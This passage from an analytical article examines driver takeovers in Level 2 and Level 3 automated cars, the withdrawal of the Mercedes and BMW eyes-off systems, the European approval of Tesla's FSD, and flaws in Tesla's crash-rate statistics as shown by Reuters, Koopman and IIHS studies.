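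If the car mistakes the barrier for open road, it won't brake or ask the driver to take over. An attentive Level 2 driver had about two seconds to notice, but a Level 3 driver watching a film has no reason to look up. A Level 3 car must therefore miss far fewer hazards than a Level 2 car to be as safe. If supervising drivers caught 98 per cent of a system's serious errors, a system with no supervisor could make only one-fiftieth as many. If they caught only 72 per cent, the share of drivers who avoided the obstacle in the test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues, it could make a little over a quarter as many.

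### Two Level 3 systems and their withdrawal

Mercedes-Benz won German approval for its Drive Pilot system in December 2021. It introduced the system in the United States in late 2023 on the S-Class and the electric EQS, according to Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Mercedes later raised the top speed to 95 km/h (59 mph), but told Carscoops that this applied only in Germany and that American cars remained limited to 60 km/h. The system worked only on limited stretches of motorway in California and Nevada, and drivers could not switch it on in rain or at night, according to Particle.news' *Mercedes Pauses Drive Pilot Level 3, Drops ‘Eyes‑Off’ From Upcoming S‑Class Refresh*, a digest of press reports.

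BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drove the 7 Series on German motorways at up to 60 km/h. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) promoted its ability to work in the dark. BMWBlog reported that it did not work in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry conditions below 3°C.

Both companies have since retreated from Level 3. In January 2026 Mercedes suspended Drive Pilot and left it out of the revised S-Class. Electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that BMW planned to drop its system with the 7 Series update at the end of April, and BMW later confirmed this. Heise's *Autonomous Driving* reported that these had been the only Level 3 cars on sale in Germany. CarExpert's *BMW axing eyes off autonomous driving technology on flagship* lists Stellantis and Honda among other makers that have stepped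 back from Level 3.

Mercedes representatives told WardsAuto that the company was still developing a Level 3 system, for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h). Meanwhile, Mercedes has returned to systems that drivers must supervise. Dagens PS's *Rattlöst i Rom* reported that in November 2026 German authorities approved its MB.Drive Assist Pro, which drives from point to point while the driver watches the road. The system is due on sale in Germany and the United States in the first half of 2027.

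The makers' main explanation was that the systems cost too much for the few situations in which they worked. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that BMW had "managed rather than solved" the handover problem. The conditions the companies chose fit that argument. At 60 km/h in a traffic jam, a car can stop gently within 35 metres, and stopping in its lane is less dangerous to the traffic behind. Traffic jams are therefore the easiest place to keep the Level 3 promise, but they are a small part of most people's driving. Because so few buyers chose these systems, there is little evidence from the road about how well ordinary drivers respond to a takeover request.

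### Who is liable while the car drives

The driver of a Level 2 car remains responsible for what the car does. Level 3 moves part of that responsibility to the maker, which can hardly blame drivers for not watching the road after telling them they didn't have to. Mercedes told reporters in 2022 that it would accept responsibility for Drive Pilot's driving while the system was on. Particle.news' *BMW to Drop Level‑3 ‘Personal Pilot’ From 7 Series* mentions the heavier liability as background to BMW's decision to drop the system, although BMW's stated reasons were commercial.

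Liability depends on national law, not on Regulation 157. Since 2017, German law has allowed Level 3 drivers to turn their attention away from driving. They must take over without delay when the car prompts them, or when obvious circumstances show that the system is no longer working properly. A driver who fails to respond to such circumstances could therefore share the blame even if the car gave no warning. The owner's insurer normally compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from the maker if the system was defective.

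British law also makes the insurer pay first if a car causes a crash while driving itself, but only if the government has listed the model as self-driving. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* covers that list and the cars approved under Regulation 157. The Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, goes further by protecting the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way the car drives. After a takeover request, that protection lasts only until the time allowed for taking over runs out. The length of that time therefore matters legally as well as practically, and Britain's Department for Transport has questioned whether ten seconds is enough.

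### What looking away costs

The strongest argument for Level 3 is that most people can respond to a loud alarm, while few can keep checking a reliable machine for hours. The fallback stop protects drivers who don't respond.

The main drawback is that drivers are slower to start taking over, especially if they have to put down a phone or another device. Regulation 157 requires the car to switch off entertainment on its own screens when it asks the driver to take over, but the car cannot do that for a phone or a book. Even so, ten seconds of notice is more than three times the average takeover time in the pooled experiments. The fallback stop matters most for the slowest drivers, who may need longer.

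Drivers in the experiment by Gold and colleagues drove better when asked to take over earlier, but the extra time is wasted if the driver has not noticed the request. This supports the four-second limit for stepping up the warning.

A few of the pooled experiments also support staged alerts, since drivers took over sooner when they could anticipate the request and when it included a sound. A car that announces two kilometres ahead that its motorway section is ending uses both effects and gives the driver time to finish a message and put the phone down. The car can give this notice only when it can predict the ending.

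Some engineers would avoid an abrupt handover by having the driver and the car steer together. In a 2015 simulator study, Bastiaan Petermeijer, David Abbink and Joost de Winter gave drivers steady guidance through the steering wheel. The guidance kept drivers closer to the middle of the lane, but when it cut out unexpectedly in a bend, they strayed further than drivers who had received less guidance. Fading it out should reduce the problem, and Regulation 157 allows a car to reduce its steering support gradually after a takeover. This could help during the 35 to 40 seconds that drivers in the Leeds simulator needed to settle into their lane.

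Stopping is also risky, because other drivers or other cars' software may fail to detect a car stopped in a live motorway lane, as the two deaths in 2026 involving stationary Teslas illustrate. The regulation therefore requires faster Level 3 cars to be able to move to the hard shoulder or a slower lane before they stop.

### Supervised driving on chosen roads

General Motors and Ford still require the driver to watch the road, but they limit where the system works. GM's Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways and other roads that the companies have mapped, while a camera tracks the driver's eyes. Because the map shows where the mapped section ends, the car can warn the driver early, as a Level 3 car does before a planned exit. Super Cruise also brings the car to a stop if the driver ignores its warnings.

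The limits remove many of the situations that caused trouble for Autopilot, such as crossing lorries and T-junctions, so the driver has fewer errors to catch. But the system can still fail without warning on the remaining roads, and those errors are no easier to notice. In February and March 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. NHTSA found that Ford's cruise control disregarded radar echoes from stationary objects at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more, to avoid braking for no reason. Autopilot's engineers had faced the same trade-off years earlier.

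### Europe's approvals of FSD

UN Regulation 171, available on the European Union's law database, EUR-Lex, sets international minimum safety requirements for supervised systems. It calls them "driver control assistance systems" and treats them as SAE Level 2. The driver stays in charge, so there is no ten-second wait for them to take over and no guarantee that the system will ask them to before every error.

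The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing, according to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026). Reports differ on the legal basis. The Next Web (2026) put the approval under Regulation 171, but according to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*, it did not rest on EU-wide rules. According to UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU*, RDW used Article 39 of the EU's approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology that does not comply with existing rules. These accounts could all be right if Tesla met Regulation 171 where it applied and used the exemption for the rest.

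According to RDW, sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel. Drivers may let go of the wheel, but if they are repeatedly inattentive, the car temporarily stops them from using the system. RDW also warned that the European and American versions of the software are not comparable, so a good or bad record in one market does not carry over directly to the other.

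In June, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* described more than 1,000 test runs and a requirement that Tesla report monthly instead of yearly. By then, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents". RDW did not define a relevant incident or say how many times drivers had to take over. In April it had called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems, but in June only "at least as safe".

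Tesla changed the European version again in November. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reported that drivers can now let the car exceed the speed limit it has recognised by at most 10 per cent, down from 50 per cent. The lower maximum shortens the distance a driver needs to take over and stop. On a road with a 100 km/h limit, a driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds needs about 130 metres to stop from the limit, 150 metres from 110 km/h and 240 metres from 150 km/h.

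Later that month RDW approved earlier warnings for inattentive drivers and a rule that drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. Most European countries cap motorway speeds at 130 km/h or less, so the hands-on rule will seldom apply. The earlier warnings matter more because they apply at ordinary speeds. American drivers may take their hands off the wheel at any speed.

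On 20 November, Italy joined the Netherlands and the ten countries that had already recognised the Dutch approval, bringing the group to 12, according to UA.News' *Italy preliminarily approves Tesla driver assistance system*. Chen (2026) noted in *Tesla’s assisted driving system gets the green light for rollout in Italy* that an EU vote was still to come. National ministries can approve the system only for their own roads, while EU-wide approval needs the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The 12 countries represent a little under 30 per cent. Germany's transport minister has backed a quick approval, according to Stan (2026) in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, but even with Germany and France the supporters would fall slightly short.

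The committee may vote on 15 December 2026, according to *Q&A* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group. *Tesla Faces Crucial Dec. 15 EU Vote on Self-Driving Tech* (Bhattacharjee) reports that in September the council urged regulators to reject the system because drivers could let it exceed speed limits, and that France and Sweden also raised objections. A rejection could cancel the national approvals. In December, *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi) reported that the European Commission had confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before any EU-wide approval.

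Tesla's evidence is disputed. According to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, Tesla compared FSD cars driven by its own engineers with cars driven by ordinary owners. The FSD cars had covered too few miles to compare crash rates, so Tesla used measures such as hard braking and horn use instead. Traffic-safety researchers considered some of these poor indicators of danger. The choice of drivers also makes takeovers harder to judge, because engineers are likely to watch more closely than an owner who has commuted with the system for months.

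Yeniçağ's *Tesla'nın AB'den beklediği onay oylaması ertelendi* reported that the same committee had approved Ford's BlueCruise in March 2024, with Germany as its sponsor. That approval covered hands-free driving only on motorways. Approving Tesla's system would extend hands-free supervision to city streets, where a driver may need to react to a pedestrian or cyclist within a second or two.

### Cars with no driver to call on

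Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, so there is no handover. When a car's software can't determine how to proceed, it can request guidance from remote staff, but they do not steer the car or brake for it in an emergency. The car has to find a safe place to stop on its own, without waiting for a passenger to respond.

This solves the problem of the inattentive driver, but the software can still be wrong. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark, and the company suspended its service. The same month, Waymo recalled its software after cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The stalled cars had detected a problem and stopped, but the cars that passed the buses had not detected their error. Passing the buses was the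 driverless version of a silent failure, which nobody inside the car can correct.

Tesla has begun carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, UNN reported. A passenger who sees a lorry that the car has missed can't brake for it. A better warning about glare or dust would at least give an attentive driver in Tesla's other cars a chance to take over, but a Cybercab has no driver to warn, so its software has to recognise that its view is poor and slow down or stop.

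## Do crash figures show that supervised automation is safer than ordinary driving?

Tesla answers doubts about supervision with crash statistics. If cars using FSD crash much less often than other cars, their drivers must be correcting the software in time on almost every trip, even if people react slowly in simulators. Tesla's figures show far fewer crashes with FSD on. How much of the difference is due to FSD depends on which crashes Tesla counts and which cars, roads and drivers it compares.

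### Tesla's figures

In its October 2026 safety report, Tesla counted 1,579 major collisions in 9.48 billion miles driven with FSD in North America over 12 months. Tesla Mag, a French site for Tesla owners, published the results.

| How the vehicle was driven | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 6,006,200 | 1,760,823 |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 685,390 |
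| Tesla driven by hand, without those features (built before 2014) | 845,915 | 285,435 (estimate) |
| Average US vehicle (Tesla's estimate) | 660,164 | 225,322 (estimate) |

The active safety features include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another restraint. Tesla also counts impacts that change the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. It counts all collisions regardless of fault. With 1,579 major collisions, chance would move the FSD figure by only about 5 per cent either way, so any serious error must come from the method.

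Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any moment in the five seconds before impact, even if the driver had already taken over. A crash three seconds after a takeover therefore counts as an FSD crash, while one eight seconds after counts as manual driving.

Tesla claims that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than the US average. The table splits that factor into three steps. Teslas built before 2014, with no automation and no active safety features, went 1.3 times as far between major collisions as the average vehicle. Newer Teslas driven by hand went 2.4 times as far as those older Teslas, and Teslas on FSD went three times as far as the newer ones driven by hand. FSD can account for the last step at most. Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet "the most direct and statistically valid" one.

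### The estimated national average

No federal agency publishes a figure that matches Tesla's definition of a major collision, so Tesla calculated its own. It divided the Federal Highway Administration's estimate of the miles that all US vehicles travel by the number of vehicles in a NHTSA sample of police-reported crashes. That sample covers crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed.

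In May 2026 Reuters published an investigation of these statistics, which the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2026) carried in full. Eleven traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters, and ten of them said it amounted to misleading marketing. Their main objection was that Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with a much broader group of crashes in other vehicles, including many that required a tow truck but were too mild to set off an airbag. The same federal data show which of those crashes did set off airbags.

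Tesla claimed that cars on FSD or Autopilot went ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation using airbag crashes for both groups and got about three times. Two other researchers checked his work. He warned that this did not make FSD three times safer, because the comparison still had other flaws.

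Tripling the national estimate in the October table, as a rough version of Benedetti's correction, gives about two million miles per major collision, almost exactly Tesla's figure for its own cars driven by hand. Teslas would be expected to do better, because the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of most makes have emergency braking and other features that prevent crashes. Part of the explanation may be that Tesla's sensors record deployments that police never hear about. NHTSA estimates that 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage, and 32 per cent of those with injuries, go unreported. Missing reports make the national average look safer than it is, so this flaw in the comparison, unlike some others, works against Tesla.

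The national figure for minor collisions is even weaker. Tesla assumed that the average American vehicle has the same ratio of minor to major collisions as a Tesla driven by hand. It also used proportions from its own fleet to split the national average between highways and other roads. The claim that FSD has seven times fewer minor collisions therefore compares it with an estimated national rate.

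### How the choice of roads changes the result

Comparing Teslas with Teslas removes most of the difference in the cars' age and equipment, but drivers still choose where to switch FSD on. Motorways have no junctions, cyclists or oncoming traffic, and are much safer per mile. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) reports that interstates carried 26 per cent of US traffic in 2021 but had 10 per cent of the crashes. Other roads therefore had about three times as many crashes per mile.

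Suppose a system is exactly as safe as a person driving by hand, with both having one major collision per three million miles on motorways and one per million miles on other roads. Each covers 100 million miles, but drivers use the system more on motorways.

| | Motorway miles | Collisions there | Other miles | Collisions there | Total collisions | Miles per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
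| System on | 60 million | 20 | 40 million | 40 | 60 | 1.67 million |
| Driven by hand | 30 million | 10 | 70 million | 70 | 80 | 1.25 million |

The system appears to go a third farther between collisions than a person does, although it is no safer on either kind of road. If it had 20 per cent more collisions than a person over the same distance on each kind of road, its total would rise from 60 to 72, and it would still look safer overall.

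In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, examined Tesla's November 2025 figures. He noted that Tesla claimed seven times fewer major collisions than the US average overall, but about 5.9 times fewer on highways and five times fewer on other roads. The overall advantage can be larger than both only because the cars being compared were driven on different mixes of roads.

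The mix of roads explains only part of the gap. In the example, even if people driving by hand never used a motorway, the system's record would be only 1.67 times as good. The example's 60 per cent motorway share is realistic for FSD, since *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) put 42 per cent of FSD miles off the highway. The mix of the two kinds of road therefore accounts for at most about half of the threefold gap, and probably less.

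Differences within each kind of road may account for more. Tesla defines highways by map data, the number of lanes and controlled access, but does not give the exact cutoff. Koopman cites Pennsylvania data in which state highways without controlled access had 6.5 times the death rate of the state's toll motorway.

The mix of roads was a larger problem in Tesla's older statistics, which included Autopilot, because Autopilot drivers do most of their miles on motorways. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles on Autopilot, compared with one per 702,000 miles nationally, according to Hareyan in Torque News. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, adjusted earlier Tesla figures for the share of motorway driving and concluded in 2024 that crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. In November 2025, Tesla dropped Autopilot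 from the calculation and kept only FSD.

### Drivers, conditions and the five-second rule

Drivers also choose when to use FSD. Researchers told Reuters that people often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic, where it feels unsafe. FSD may also switch itself off in strong sun glare, which makes driving harder for people too. In both cases, the difficult miles count as manual driving. Average FSD use in late 2025 was low enough to leave drivers many such choices. Koopman divided Tesla's total of 6.4 billion FSD miles by about 2.9 million equipped US cars and got about 2,200 miles per car, although many of those owners had never activated the system.

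The people who pay for FSD may also differ from other Tesla owners, for example by being older or living where the roads are better. In the table, pre-2014 Teslas did 28 per cent better than the national average without any of the later technology, which hints at how much drivers can matter. Some of that gap may come from the mismatch between airbag and tow-truck crashes.

The five-second rule can also make FSD look safer, because a driver who takes over in a bad position may struggle with the car for more than five seconds before crashing. NHTSA requires carmakers to report crashes that happen up to 30 seconds after a system was last on. Tesla defends five seconds as the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control. The average takeover time in the pooled experiments was shorter, at 2.72 seconds, but slow takeovers are the most likely to end in a crash.

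The rule could explain the whole threefold gap only if about 3,100 more major collisions a year happened between 5 and 30 seconds after FSD switched off. There is no sign of that many in the federal data. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 950 Tesla crashes with airbags deployed in the first nine months of 2026, using the 30-second rule and including Autopilot. That pace gives about 1,270 a year, fewer than the 1,579 that Tesla attributes to FSD. The two counts differ slightly in scope, because Tesla's also includes Canada and Mexico and restraints other than airbags. The comparison also assumes that Tesla reports all the crashes it should, and NHTSA is investigating whether it does.

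Tesla's count can miss the most violent crashes, because the company receives no data if the impact destroys the car's communications equipment. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said this had happened. The missing crashes make Tesla look safer relative to the national average. They matter less when comparing the FSD and hand-driven rows, because crashes of both kinds can go unreported.

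Koopman argues that the report supports no useful conclusion about FSD's safety, and that a fair comparison might show FSD to be more dangerous. His view is stricter than the figures require. Using Tesla's highway data, he calculated that cars on FSD went 1.8 times as far between major collisions as manually driven Teslas. Several objections together might reverse that advantage, though no single one does, and outsiders cannot check because Tesla does not share the underlying data.

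### The senators' letter and Tesla's response

Tesla's leaders have used these numbers to sell cars and reassure investors. Its finance chief said in July 2025 that FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. At a shareholder meeting that November, Musk used a chart to claim 85 per cent fewer crashes and said Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text while driving.

Senators Markey and Blumenthal took up Reuters' findings in a letter to NHTSA dated 16 June 2026 and published by Senator Markey's office (2026). They argued that misleading statistics can encourage drivers to rely on FSD too much. They asked whether the agency had ever evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them, and wanted an answer by early July. They also urged NHTSA to make companies report miles travelled, road type and the methods behind any public safety claim.

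NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter, and Tesla did not respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). Tesla had also not answered Reuters' detailed questions in May, when NHTSA referred questions about Tesla's claims to the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC, which polices advertising, declined to comment.

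Tesla's safety page contains the closest thing to a reply, although a version of it existed before the investigation. The company concedes that its national estimate depends on unavoidable assumptions that could skew it in either direction. It maintains that the benefit of FSD is "clear and undeniable", mainly because of the comparison with its own manually driven cars.

Tesla also gave its American statistics to European regulators, Claims Journal reported. It has since published a European comparison between Teslas using FSD and hand-driven Teslas in the same countries, counted from the day each country approved FSD. zecar, an electric-car site, gives the period as 10 April to 26 July 2026 and advises caution until someone outside Tesla has verified the result. Cars on FSD had covered only about 15 million miles in Europe by June. At Tesla's North American rates, that distance would produce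 about seven major collisions with hand driving and two or three with FSD, so a couple more or fewer by chance would change the ratio a great deal.

### What federal crash reports can show

The main public record that does not depend on Tesla's choice of method comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, a rule that requires carmakers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA designed the rule to give early warning of defects, and a report does not mean that the system caused the crash. The data can include a Tesla that another car hit from behind, or one whose driver switched FSD off 20 seconds before the crash and then made a mistake.

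The number of reports is growing quickly. Tesla reported 207 crashes for May 2026, more than the 157 it reported for all of 2021, according to Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month*. UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed*, citing Electrek's analysis, gives 264 for September. Tesla files 85 per cent of all reports about driver assistance.

None of these counts is a crash rate, and NHTSA does not require companies to report how many miles their systems drive. Tesla has far more cars using such systems than it had in 2021, and they drive many more miles. Its cars also transmit crash data automatically, while many other makers' cars do not, so Tesla learns of crashes that a competitor might miss.

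Motorhead reported that airbag crashes rose 160 per cent on highways and 186 per cent on other roads from the first nine months of 2025 to the same months of 2026, and concluded that FSD has become less safe than human drivers. The increases cannot show this, because they include Autopilot and do not measure how often people crash on the same roads.

Counts of deaths have the same limits, and they differ between sources. By September 2026, Electrek's database had 4,669 Tesla reports since 2019, of which 69 were marked as fatal. BGR's *Tesla's FSD Feature May Be Popular With Seniors* cites the website Tesla Deaths, which counted 65 fatal crashes with Autopilot or FSD on by November 2025. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026), published in The Driven in November, describes further cases.

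The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, the 9.48 billion miles that Teslas drove on FSD in one year would have produced about 100 deaths, more than Electrek's total for seven years of Autopilot and FSD together. The comparison favours Tesla less than it seems to, because those miles include a large share of motorway driving in fairly new cars, where deaths are rarer, and the reports may be incomplete. Still, it suggests that supervised FSD is not killing people at several times the ordinary rate.

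Tesla withholds most of the detail needed for a better test. Electrek found that the company had redacted the crash description in 99.9 per cent of 3,763 reports, citing confidential business information. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs, Artvoice reported. Tesla also withholds the software version and whether the system was approved for that road, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes*.

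A crash near Naples, Florida, killed three people in May 2026. The public record lists a driver-assistance system as on and the car's speed as 71 mph, but it does not include whether the system was Autopilot or FSD, or whether the driver tried to take over. The record appeared among the September filings, more than three months after the crash.

Outsiders cannot calculate FSD's crash rate because the software version is missing. Tesla publishes the miles driven on FSD, but the crashes NHTSA publishes include those on Autopilot, and nobody outside Tesla and the agency can separate the two.

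### What insurers' researchers found

IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), check whether cars equipped with partial automation crash less than the same models without it. They count crashes whether or not the system was on, so drivers cannot improve the result by using it only where driving is easy. Neither organisation had to rely on a carmaker's crash counts.

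HLDI (2019) reported early evidence that ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, was preventing crashes and reducing insurance losses, but its 2021 analysis did not support this. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and adding ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. BMWs with the same basic features had 13 per cent fewer such claims, or 25 per cent fewer if they also had adaptive cruise control. BMW's Level 2 system brought no further reduction either.

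This method can miss a real benefit. If a system halved crashes on interstates, where 10 per cent of all crashes happen, and owners used it for half their interstate miles, their total crashes would fall by only 2.5 per cent. That would be hard to detect among insurance claims, most of which come from minor low-speed collisions.

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore looked only at rear-end and lane-departure crashes on motorways, where a Level 2 system has the best chance of helping, using police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. The results for Nissan looked strong at first. Compared with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, those with ProPILOT Assist had 62 per cent fewer rear-end crashes, and those with only collision warning and emergency braking had 49 per cent fewer.

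She then ran the same comparison on roads with limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less. ProPILOT Assist is little use there, since its lane centring works below 37 mph only when the car is following another vehicle. Cars with the system had just as large an advantage on these roads, so something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible. Better headlights are one possible explanation, since Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark. For BMW, Cicchino found no significant reduction in lane-departure crashes on either kind of road.

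David Harkey, the president of IIHS, described partial automation as a convenience like power windows or heated seats, not a safety technology (IIHS, 2024). Cicchino's paper also cites a study of GM's Super Cruise that found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between cars with and without it. NHTSA's naturalistic study similarly found that crashes and near-crashes were no more or less common with Level 2 systems on.

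The findings do not apply directly to FSD. The cars were five to eleven years old in 2024, and their systems did little more than keep the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. FSD also drives through junctions, where it could prevent crashes that the older systems did not address, but cause others. The Nissan results still undermine the assumption behind Tesla's ratio that a lower crash rate among cars with automation must be due to the automation.

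### The errors that drivers caught

Even a perfect comparison would measure the software and the driver together. Suppose FSD makes one error every 2,000 miles that would cause a major collision if nobody intervened, and drivers miss one in 3,000 of those errors. The result is one major collision per six million miles, as in Tesla's table. The result would be the same if the software made one such error every 60,000 miles and drivers missed one in 100.

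The two cases differ in how much they depend on the driver. In the first, if complacent drivers missed one error in 1,000, there would be a major collision every two million miles, and FSD would be no safer than Teslas driven by hand. In the second, drivers would have to miss one error in 33 for FSD to lose its advantage. The example leaves out collisions that other people cause, which would raise the collision rate in both cases.

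Lambert's estimate of a couple of thousand miles between critical interventions is closer to the first case, but some of those interventions may not have been needed to prevent a collision, so the true position is unknown.

Crash statistics cannot supply the missing number, because an error that the driver corrects leaves no crash to report. Waymo does not face this problem in the same way, because its driverless cars have nobody at the wheel. It compares them with people driving in the same cities and on similar roads, and the result reflects the software, along with any help from remote staff. By Motorhead's count, Tesla's driverless robotaxis had covered nearly two million miles by the end of September 2026, with 24 reported crashes. Those crashes cannot be compared with FSD's major collisions, because companies must report much milder crashes for driverless cars.

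Tesla collects data on what its drivers correct. Former employees who labelled video for the company told Reuters they had seen clips of drivers taking over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise pedestrians on a crossing. Two large screens in their Utah office showed the miles between driver interventions, and one former employee said the figure went up and down "like the stock market" without steady improvement.

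Publishing that figure alone would not be enough because, as Electrek pointed out, interventions become rarer both when the software improves and when drivers stop paying attention. Tesla would also have to estimate, for each takeover, whether the car would have hit something if the driver had done nothing.
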